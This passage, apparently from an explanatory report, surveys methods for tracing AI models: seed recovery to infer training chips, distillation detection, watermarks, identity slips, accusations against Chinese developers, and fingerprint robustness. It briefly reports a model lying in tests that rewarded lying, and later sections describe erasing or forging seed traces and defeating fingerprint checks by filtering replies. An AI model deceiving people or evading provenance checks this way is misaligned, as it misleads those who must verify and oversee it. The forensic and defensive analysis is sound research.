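Both rows use the same seed, and their lists match in the first three positions but differ from the fourth on. Anyone who knows the seed and can see the fourth value can tell how many workers there were.

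The number of workers depends on how many processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors, the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using…* lists 132 units for Hopper chips, 148 for Blackwell's B series and 152 for its GB series, with 2,048 workers (threads) per unit when the set of weights is large. A Hopper chip therefore has 270,336 workers and a B300 has 303,104. The first worker's second number is at position 270,337 on the Hopper chip and 303,105 on the B300. A set of fewer than 270,000 weights would look the same on both. The method also can't distinguish between chips with the same number of units, such as a B200 and a B300, or the common Hopper chips.

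DePue didn't know the seeds, so he tried about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, then checked the best ones on weights he had kept out of the search, Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. A search that large will produce some high scores by chance. If chance scores follow a bell curve, about eight in six trillion will lie more than 7 standard deviations above the average. DePue put the strongest accidental match at about 8 standard deviations. The strongest results for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385, so luck can't explain them.

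He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results matched the disclosures every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. That record alone is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI của Trung Quốc* notes that the latest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper rather than Blackwell.

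### Tests on real chips

For two of the six models, DePue ran PyTorch on actual Blackwell hardware. He selected 469 rows of weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash that seemed to have kept their starting values, and a B300 reproduced 445 of them bit for bit. Sixteen of the other 24 were highly correlated with the B300's output, and training had partly changed the remaining 8, according to the Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*. An H100, a Hopper chip, reproduced none of the rows. Changing the seed by one also broke the match.

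DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, gave the opposite result. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 starting values DePue had found in it, and the B300 failed to. This is the best evidence that the method separates the two generations, because a fault in the procedure that made files look like Blackwell's output would have affected V3 as well.

DePue ran a smaller test on Moonshot's Kimi K3, comparing the output of a rented GB200 with 13 preserved rows. Kasanmascheff writes that the chip reproduced all of them, while Soha describes the match as a very high correlation, which is weaker than a bit-for-bit match.

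| Model | Developer | Processing units | Matching Blackwell chips | Tested on a real chip | AMD ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 148 | B200 or B300 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | No | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 148 | B200 or B300 | No | No |
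| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | No | No |

The six cases are not independent, because Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so K3.1-Pro inherited K3's starting values. Starting values are therefore useful for tracing descent as well as hardware. A single file can also contain values from two periods. Financial Express reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code consists of Hopper-era weights plus a small part that matches a B200 or B300, as one would expect if Moonshot had added a new component to an older model.

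### Other hardware

An AMD chip could have produced the same layouts. The MI300X normally has 304 processing units, but when DePue left only 148 or 152 active on a real one, he got the same arrangement of values as on the Blackwell chips. He then distinguished the two makers by tiny differences in how their chips do arithmetic. In V4-Flash, he found 377 preserved values for which Nvidia's and AMD's chips compute different results. Nvidia's result matched the preserved value in 363 cases and AMD's in none.

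He could not make this distinction for the other five models. He thinks AMD chips are unlikely for them because someone would have had to switch off the same number of units on every chip that took part in initialization, for no obvious reason. AMD chips would not rule out an export violation anyway, since The Vanguard USA notes that the United States restricts their export to China too.

A developer can also initialize a model on a CPU. PyTorch uses a different random generator on CPUs, and the values it produces don't depend on how many cores the CPU has. An examiner might still recover the seed from such a model but would learn nothing about the chips used for training. DePue's method requires a model with public weights and a pattern made on a graphics chip, and even then it can fail. He recovered no such pattern from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

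### From starting values to an export violation

Initialization takes a tiny fraction of the time that training does, and a developer can copy the starting weights to other machines afterwards. So the Unemployment Labs report says that its evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". The inference is reasonable because training software normally initializes a model at the start of the job, on the chips that will train it. It would be odd for a company with enough Blackwell chips to move the model to slower ones for training, though a company with only a few might have done so.

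DePue's estimates of how many chips the companies used assume that they trained on the same hardware. He estimates that V4-Flash took 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwell chips running for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500 chips. No one can confirm these figures from the weights, and according to The Vanguard USA, the report expresses little confidence in them.

The weights also contain no information about where the chips were, who owned them or how the developers got access, and the legal question depends on those facts. As far as Tom's Hardware could tell, Chinese companies may legally rent Blackwell chips in other countries. But licensing rules can cover exports of the chips to a company outside China if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to US guidance from May 2026 cited by Kasanmascheff.

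Other evidence had already suggested the use of Blackwell chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had acquired about 2,000 of them. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand. Neither claim came with published technical evidence, but both are based on something other than the model files, so they make DePue's reading more probable than the weights alone would.

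No outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, according to a November 14 analysis by New Runtime that Soha cites. The analysis also found that the public code came with data for five sets of weights, but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. DePue offers the scripts and test outputs to reviewers on request, and outsiders could repeat the tests with little difficulty because the weights are public and anyone can rent the chips. According to Soha, DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently checked the results, but he did not name them, and both companies compete with the four developers. The Vanguard USA found no comment from the four developers as of mid-November.

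### Same seed, separate models

DePue recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but V4-Flash's preserved weights did not come from V3. In tests, the chip that reproduced one model's rows did not reproduce the other's, so DeepSeek must have generated V4-Flash's rows afresh, using the old seed on new hardware. Its engineers most likely reused a settings file.

Unrelated teams can also choose the same seed, because people tend to pick memorable numbers such as 42 or leave the default in place. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a page of documentation for training software, lists a default seed of 1234 that controls both the starting weights and the order of the training data. If one team in five used a certain default, and a suspect model and a reference model both had that seed, the likelihood ratio in favour of a common origin would be at most 5. If both had the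 same 15-digit seed, a coincidence would be very unlikely, though two models by the same team could still share it without either containing the other's weights.

Two teams that use the same seed, software, kind of chip and model dimensions may also start with identical weights, and their trained models may then have identical embeddings for tokens that appear in neither model's training data. SeedPrints could correctly report a common origin in this case, but that would not show that one team had copied the other's trained model. The independence test by Zhu and colleagues has the same limitation, since it assumes that unrelated models start from separately drawn weights. To show copying, an examiner would need evidence that the models also shared some of their training, such as trained weights that are closer than those of two models trained separately from the same starting weights.

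### Erasing and faking the traces

Before one of DeepSeek's releases, a US official told Reuters that the company had trained the model on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia and would probably remove technical traces of the chips, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. If DeepSeek did try this with the V4 models, it did not remove the traces of their random starting values.

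Developers who know about the clearest traces should be able to remove them easily. The embeddings of tokens that never appear have no effect on ordinary replies, so a developer can replace them without making the model worse. The fainter resemblance in trained weights is harder to remove, because changing those weights can make the model worse. A developer can also prevent tracing by choosing a seed that nobody could find. PyTorch accepts about 18 billion billion seeds, and a search of six trillion would cover one in three million of them, even for a single chip layout. DePue's search succeeded because the developers had picked seeds within its range.

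Tong and colleagues tested SeedPrints only against ordinary changes such as fine-tuning and merging, so it is unknown whether the method withstands deliberate attempts to remove the traces. It compares numbered outputs and feeds both models the same list of random numbers, so the harmless reordering that defeats a direct comparison of weights would probably defeat SeedPrints too, unless the examiner undid it first.

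Someone can fake these traces for the same reason they can erase them. Anyone who knows a seed and a chip's layout can calculate the starting values without owning the chip, and four of DePue's six identifications rely on calculation alone. Someone could write those values into the unused rows of another model to make it appear to have begun on Blackwell hardware, or copy the unused rows of a DeepSeek model to suggest descent from it. DeepSeek and the other three companies had no evident motive to fake traces in their own models, and DePue used the weights they had published. If an unknown person uploaded the file, a match only in the unused rows is weak evidence. A match is more convincing if it extends to the faint traces in the trained weights, because the simplest way to produce those is to train a model from the same starting values.

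## Detecting that a model was trained on another model's outputs

Distillation lets a developer learn from a rival's model without having its weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The disputes concern developers who distil a competitor's model, usually in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

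Comparing weights can't detect that a student model was trained on a teacher model's outputs, because the teacher contributes only text. The student may pick up behaviour from that text, such as the teacher's phrasing, mistakes, ways of refusing or name, or a statistical mark that the teacher's owner put there. But most developers train on the public web, which now contains a great many chatbot replies, so a useful test has to distinguish a student from a model that only learned from the same public text as everyone else.

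### Guessing the teacher from the student's text

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small and old language model, on the outputs of five larger models. They then tried to identify which model's outputs each copy had been trained on.

The two most obvious methods for identifying a student model's teacher failed. Measuring how similar the student's text was to a candidate's did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.52. The other method assumes that a teacher will assign a high probability to its student's writing, but Google's Gemma assigned unusually low probabilities to summaries by its own student.

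Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers labelled each word with its part of speech and collected the 50 most common sequences of four, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition ("the new model of"). They trained a classifier on these patterns in the teachers' texts and applied it to the students' texts. It was 51% to 71% accurate over seven tasks, compared with 20% for guessing and 44% to 68% for a classifier that used word sequences. The 51% to 71% range comes from the paper's results table, and the paper's text gives slightly lower figures for some tasks.

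Each student model learned only one narrow task from a single teacher, and the true teacher was always among the candidates. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning, multiple teachers, or teachers trained on the same data could each obscure the signal. All three conditions might well apply to a commercial chatbot.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get much better results by measuring what training changed. They need an earlier version of the suspect model, ideally from before the suspected distillation. The method has four steps:

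1. Put the same questions to every candidate teacher and collect the replies.
2. Calculate the suspect's loss on each reply, which is the average of −log(probability) over the reply's tokens. A low loss means that the model predicts the text well.
3. Calculate the earlier version's loss on the same replies.
4. Subtract the suspect's loss from the earlier version's. The candidate with the largest average improvement is the most likely teacher.

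Here is an invented example:

| Source of the replies | Earlier version's loss | Suspect's loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Teacher B | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The suspect model predicts A's replies better than B's, but so did its earlier version, perhaps because A writes plain text that any model can predict. Compared with that earlier version, the suspect has improved far more on B's replies than on A's, so B is the more likely teacher.

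The researchers tested this on 19 students of three teachers, with a fourth model as an extra candidate. The method identified the right teacher every time. When they used only the student's own loss, without the earlier version, they failed to identify the teacher of any student of GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-8B. One small model's teacher was already identifiable after 32 training examples. The researchers also tested seven published models known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1, and the method correctly picked it out of ten candidates for all seven.

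Those successes depended on R1's reasoning, the long working-out it writes before an answer. When Rawat and colleagues used only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so an outsider testing for distillation from GPT or Claude would usually have only the final answers. The method also worked less well when the teacher had been given unusual instructions. When the researchers had Llama write in a special format, the method identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. This rose to three after they showed Llama examples of the student's replies.

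Naming the best candidate assumes that the model had a teacher. To test that assumption, the researchers measure the gap between the top two candidates. They report distillation only if the gap is significantly above a threshold on two separate sets of questions and both sets point to the same teacher. With a threshold set on other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students and made no false accusations when the true teacher was missing from the list. With a threshold set only on students of other teachers, it also detected 13 but made five false accusations in 19 tests, so a positive result had a likelihood ratio of only 2.6. An investigation of a new commercial model is more like the second case, because there may be no known students of the same teachers to calibrate on.

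Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose training is unknown. Alibaba's QwQ-32B had improved most over its November 2024 preview on replies by DeepSeek-R1, which came out two months before QwQ-32B. When they tested R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The R1 result is harder to interpret because the earlier version used for comparison was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model, so the comparison includes everything DeepSeek had changed since. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, call these results preliminary.

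### Marks in the teacher's text

The owner of a teacher model can watermark its text to make it easier to trace. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens select a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, before each new token. The service slightly favours tokens on this list. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Tom Sander and others, found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up the watermark's preference for certain "green" tokens. The appendix to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains the test. The examiner feeds watermarked text to the suspect model, records the model's most probable next token at each position, and counts how many of these tokens are green. Each combination of preceding tokens counts only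 once, because repeats would not be independent evidence.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and the examiner scores 10,000 positions. A model that never learned from the marked text should predict about 5,000 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,250 or more, at least five standard deviations above the expected count, would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million tests.

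Sander and others concluded that the test can detect training on watermarked text with high confidence, but that training on unmarked text is hard to detect in the most realistic conditions. A match shows that the model was trained on watermarked text, but not that its developer queried the service, since the developer could have collected the replies from public pages or bought them.

The calculation also fails for some watermarks, such as WaterMax, which generates several versions of a passage and keeps the one with the strongest mark. It therefore tends to keep text in which the most likely tokens happened to be green. A model that resembles the generator will predict those same tokens, so it will score well above half even if it never trained on the text. An examiner can guard against this by running the test on models known to be unrelated.

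A watermark cannot help with text that a service produced before adding it, and Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that later training can weaken or remove a watermark that a model has inherited. They found a natural mark in the writing of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use unusually many characters outside the basic English set. They measured how much better a suspect predicts o1's text when those characters are intact than when codes replace them, again relative to an earlier version of the suspect. The difference was 0.057 to 0.073 for four models trained on o1's outputs. For nine models with no known connection to o1, it was at most 0.037 and usually close to zero. The researchers consider this a clue rather than proof that a model was trained on o1's outputs.

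The protections that Anthropic announced in 2026 may prevent distillation, but they wouldn't help an examiner recognise a student model. In February, Anthropic said it was developing ways to make Claude's replies less useful for training without harming ordinary customers. By October, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, it said that new measures had cut the data harvested by rivals by about 90 to 99%.

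### Subliminal learning

A student model can acquire its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and others reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. The researchers instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the numbers alone. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in a small Qwen model.

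Cloud and others found that the trait generally passed on only if the teacher and student had started from the same model. A toy model with the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why the shared starting point matters. The teacher and student both start with two weights of 1, and the teacher's owner changes the teacher's weights to 1.5 and 1.2 to give it some trait. For the input (1, 1), the teacher's output is now 2.7 and the student's is 2. Ordinary training closes this gap by raising both of the student's weights by 0.35. This also raises the student's output for the input (1, 0), on which it never trained, from 1 to 1.35, which is closer to the teacher's 1.5.

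Now take a student whose weights start at 3 and −1. Its output for (1, 1) is also 2, so training raises its weights by the same 0.35. But its answer for (1, 0) goes from 3 to 3.35, further from the teacher's 1.5. The same lesson has a different effect on a model with different weights. (Even with a shared start, a student doesn't move towards the teacher on every input.)

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, student models may not show the effect when their developers train all the weights.

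If two models with the same ancestor share an odd trait, that could be a sign of distillation, even if the developer had removed every mention of the trait from the training text. But a model that a company trained from scratch on Claude's replies would probably not acquire Claude's traits from text that doesn't mention them, so the absence of those traits would be little evidence that the company hadn't used Claude's replies.

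### Models that give another model's name

In January 2025, people trying DeepSeek's chatbot noticed that it tended to call itself ChatGPT. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, thought the most likely reason was that DeepSeek had trained on millions of ChatGPT conversations, according to WTOP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025).

Many models make this mistake, however. *Some models don't identify with their official name* asked 102 models questions such as "who are you?" in several languages, with 56 requests per model and no system prompt. It flagged 38 of them (37%) for giving a wrong identity. If undistilled models made the mistake at that rate, it would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2.7 in favour of distillation. The true ratio could be higher, because some of the 38 may have learned from the model they named.

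In 2026, users reported that two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, called themselves Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* (Berczi and Kim, 2026) tested whether the two had learned more than the name. The first test asked each model ten times what it was, with an empty system prompt. GLM gave its own name every time. On July 17, Kimi answered "Kimi" six times and "Claude" four times, which is compatible with a true rate of "Claude" answers from 17% to 69%. On July 20, Kimi gave its own name in all ten runs and never called itself Claude in 40 further samples, so Moonshot had probably changed something on its servers.

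They then added one line to the system prompt assigning an identity, such as "You are Claude", and compared how seven Chinese and Western models behaved with and without it. They reasoned that if a model had learned Claude as a separate character, the line should make it behave like Claude as well as use the name.

| Model | Replies with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" | Replies with "genuinely" | Replies with "I appreciate" | Replies with a long dash |
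|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
| GLM | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM told it is Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| Kimi | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| Kimi told it is Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

When told it was Claude, GLM used more of Claude's phrases. It also used far more long dashes and "I appreciate", which Claude itself hardly used here, so GLM seems to have learned a stereotype of Claude. Its share of uncensored answers on topics sensitive in China rose from 17% to 85%, but telling it that its developer was a Western laboratory had a similar effect, raising the share to 62–81%. In tests that rewarded lying, GLM lied 63–69% of the time without a system prompt and 22% of the time when told it was Claude, but giving it any assistant identity lowered the rate to 20–40%. Kimi accepted Claude's name in only five of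 ten runs, and its style hardly changed.

Berczi and Kim say that the results are not proof of distillation. A model's name is only loosely tied to its other traits. In 29 of 38 combinations of model and assigned identity, the model accepted a false name at least 90% of the time. The text that models learn from may simply contain several assistants' personas. Some developers also train their models specifically not to say "I am ChatGPT", so a model calling itself Claude but not ChatGPT is weaker evidence that it was trained on Claude's outputs. Kimi's behaviour in the safety tests resembled Claude's, but it also resembled GPT-5.2's.

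A study by Ryan Greenblatt found that most of Kimi's slips came from a single wording of the question. When he supplied the start of a reply, Kimi completed it with dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which the real Claude models never give for themselves. This might mean that Moonshot trained on records of requests to Claude, but programmers also put such names in their code, much of which is public.

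A service may also call itself Claude because it is forwarding requests to Claude. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period and showed customers the replies. Forwarding fits Kimi's July answers poorly, since neither Kimi's style nor the version names it gave matched the real Claude's. An examiner could rule out forwarding by running K3's public weights on their own machines.

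### The accusations

In January 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but neither he nor OpenAI disclosed any. OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) details, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to WTOP News. DeepSeek's papers described using distillation and open models from Meta and Alibaba, but did not describe using OpenAI's models.

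In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and traces of the infrastructure used, and that in some cases industry partners had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, it said, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic did not publish the logs. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) was careful to describe these as exchanges that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts".

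In the same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. The memo mentions accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to The News, which cites Reuters. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. The State Department later asked its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations, according to TechRadar, and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to intellectual property.

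Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers and accused more companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
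| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |

The dispute over Kimi K3 began on July 22, about a week after the model's release. Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He did not say in the statement what the information was. Moonshot denied creating K3 by distillation.

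In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA repeated the claim about Fable and K3 in a joint advisory (summarised in Caixin, 2026). They also alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 on GPT-4o data. Anthropic's report from the same month gives the claim about Fable only limited support. Anthropic writes that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Claude Opus, a less advanced model, and describes only Zhipu as targeting Fable.

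On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and found related activity among more than 15,000 users. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI attributed "a core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether a single actor was behind all the activity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the company didn't say how many attempts succeeded, which models they targeted or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the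 link to Moonshot. The busiest two days came after the release of Moonshot's K3, so anything obtained then can't have been used to train the original K3.

Citing unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter, The Information reported on October 28 that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) says that no public technical evidence verifies the allegations.

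OpenAI and Anthropic have a stake in these accusations because they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the findings in its February report to argue for restrictions on selling chips to China. Companies outside China use distillation too. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had used it on OpenAI's models to train Grok, he answered "Partly", according to a report quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026). His answer is better evidence than most of the statistics above, because he was in a position to know and had little reason to say it falsely.

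### Server logs and similar outputs

Logs can show that someone obtained a model's replies, when, and how many. They are weaker evidence of who it was, because Chinese developers reach Claude through resellers that mix many customers' traffic. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Outsiders can't check the attribution unless the company shares its logs. The logs can also miss a distiller that gets the replies from someone else. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

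Logs also don't show what happened to the replies. A company might use them to train a model, compare Claude with its own model, or get help with programming. The content and timing of the requests can make one purpose more likely. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It also says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If that is accurate, it is much better evidence of what went into the training than any count of exchanges.

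Outsiders can examine similarities between two models' outputs, and because outputs come from the finished model, they reflect what it learned. But these similarities can't show where the training text came from. A model that writes like Claude might have learned from replies that its developer collected from Claude, from replies that users posted online, or from a third model that had learned from Claude.

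The two kinds of evidence are stronger together because their innocent explanations differ. A company that used Claude only for programming would have no particular reason to produce a model that resembles Claude, and a company that trained its model on public text would not need thousands of fraudulent accounts. Even so, a company could use Claude for programming and train its model on public text without ever training on Claude's replies.

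The accused company's training records could settle the question. A lawsuit might force the company to produce them, but a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A watermark could connect the logs to the model without the company's cooperation. The provider would use a separate secret key for replies to suspicious accounts, then look for that key's mark in the predictions of the company's released model. A match would show that the model was trained on those replies or copies of them. Neither of Anthropic's reports mentions such a test.

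## How model fingerprints survive modification, removal and forgery

Most of the detection rates given so far come from the people who designed the methods, who tested them on models that nobody had tried to disguise. In a real dispute, the accused may have fine-tuned the model for ordinary reasons, or may have tried to remove its fingerprints. The accusation may also be false, whether by mistake or deliberately.

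### Ordinary changes

Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench for their survey, as a collection of models for comparing eight fingerprinting methods. It starts from seven base models with 1.1 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and TinyLlama families. Around these it gathers 65 sets of weights, including chat versions and models that people had fine-tuned, quantized, merged or trained on another model's outputs. To test methods that use only a model's replies, they also ran the seven chat models in 12 settings each, varying the system prompt or the randomness, or adding a document search. They count 149 models in total.

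In the table, an AUROC of 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Derived models recognised at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of attention weights | Weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | Weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | Activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient | How training would change the weights | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| TRAP | Replies | 0.712 | 22.7% |
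| Model Equality Testing | Replies | 0.654 | 35.6% |
| LLMmap | Replies | 0.632 | 39.2% |
| Sentence embeddings | Average meaning of replies | 0.581 | 28.2% |

The two methods that read the weights directly were almost perfect, and made mistakes only when the source was TinyLlama. One of them was used to support the accusation against Huawei's Pangu, and it looks better here than it did in that dispute. But all the unrelated models in each comparison come from the other six base models, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how often a model from some other developer would match by chance.

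At a 1% false positive rate, a match from one of the four reply-based methods has a likelihood ratio of 23 to 39. Such a match is useful evidence against a single suspect model, but these methods miss most derived models. Their reported accuracy of 82 to 89% is misleading because about six in seven models in the collection are unrelated to any given source, so always answering "unrelated" would be right about 86% of the time.

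Changes to the weights hurt the reply-based methods more than changes to the settings did. Their AUROC was 0.51 to 0.62 on fine-tuned models, not far from the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.63 to 0.76 on chat models with a role-playing system prompt. They also did better when the source was a chat model. TRAP's AUROC, for example, was 0.78 to 0.89 for chat models and 0.50 to 0.71 for pretrained ones, whose replies are less predictable.

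The benchmark is somewhat unfair to these methods, because neither Model Equality Testing nor LLMmap is meant to test whether one model derives from another. Shao and colleagues did not include LLMPrint or other tests designed for that purpose. They also shortened TRAP's search for prompts. The search still took about three hours on four models, while measuring the spread of attention weights took under a minute. Even so, the result supports the finding by Hu and others that TRAP is a poor test of descent.

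LeaFBench leaves out planted fingerprints. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compares two older kinds with a new one, a statistical pattern that the model is trained to leave in its replies on one chosen subject. After fine-tuning on chatbot conversations, none of the markers from Nasery and others' scalable scheme worked on any of the three models tested. Instructional Fingerprinting failed completely on two models and worked 40% of the time on the third, while the new fingerprint worked every time.

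Such comparisons depend on how well researchers reproduce a rival scheme. *The Shape of Ownership* re-tested Chain & Hash with a reconstructed list of replies, because the official release did not include the full list.

### Deliberate removal

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* tests ten fingerprinting schemes against a host who has the model's weights and offers it as an online service. The host knows how each scheme works but doesn't know the owner's secret questions and replies. The host also cannot run another model of the same quality, since otherwise there would be little reason to take this one. Anshul Nasery led the study, and one of the ten schemes is Nasery's own.

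A host can attack a fingerprint by changing the weights, by filtering replies or by recognising the owner's questions. Earlier tests mostly covered changes to the weights, such as fine-tuning and merging. This study focuses on attacks made while the model is running, and finds four weaknesses that many schemes share.

Seven of the ten schemes look for a fixed reply. The host can keep that reply from appearing by interfering with the model's most probable words at the start of an answer. Doing this for every customer makes ordinary answers worse, but in five of the seven schemes the model assigns a planted reply a much higher probability than an ordinary one. The host can therefore limit the interference to replies with unusually high probability. The owner can't prevent this by planting weaker markers, because fine-tuning erases those more easily.

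Four schemes use questions that don't read like natural language. A small language model assigns these questions a very low probability, so the host can detect them and refuse to answer. In one study, this test separated 128 questions from one of the schemes, RoFL, almost perfectly from real users' messages. The study didn't include LLMPrint, whose optimised prompts may have the same weakness.

In three schemes, the markers share features that the host can discover without knowing any of the questions. For instance, the pattern meant to appear only in texts on one subject also appeared in about 35% of texts on other subjects, which let the host learn part of the pattern and counteract it.

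For eight of the ten schemes, the best attack made all of the owner's questions fail. It made 94% fail for EditMF, which teaches the model invented facts about novels, and 65% for the subject-specific pattern. The attacked models generally kept at least 90% of their scores on four benchmarks, and refusing unnatural questions barely lowered the scores.

Owners can respond by accepting the planted word anywhere in the reply, or by asking the same question in several ways, though this makes false matches more likely. With these countermeasures, the attack on Chain & Hash stopped 95% of the questions from working, and the attack on EditMF stopped about 70% in one Llama model.

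These percentages measure how many questions an attack defeats, not how often it stops the owner from identifying the model. The Chain & Hash test used 128 markers, so an attack that stops 95% of them leaves about six. If an unrelated model matched each marker with a probability of 1 in 256, it would match six or more only about once in 78,000 checks. Accidental matches would be more likely in practice, because the word may appear anywhere in a reply. Still, an owner with many markers might identify the model after an attack counted as 95% successful. For the subject-specific pattern, the attack raised the median p-value for a single question from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05, but the owner can again combine the results of many questions.

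The study did not attack methods that compare weights. Filtering can't affect these methods, but a host who offers the model only as a service doesn't have to show anyone the weights, so the owner would probably need a court order to compare them.

### Keeping part of the fingerprint outside the model

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, assume that the thief controls both the weights and the replies. They also assume that thieves help each other. Once an owner has revealed a question and its reply in one lawsuit, another thief can train a stolen copy to forget them, and the older planted fingerprints they tested mostly disappeared after a few rounds of this. Their own method has five steps:

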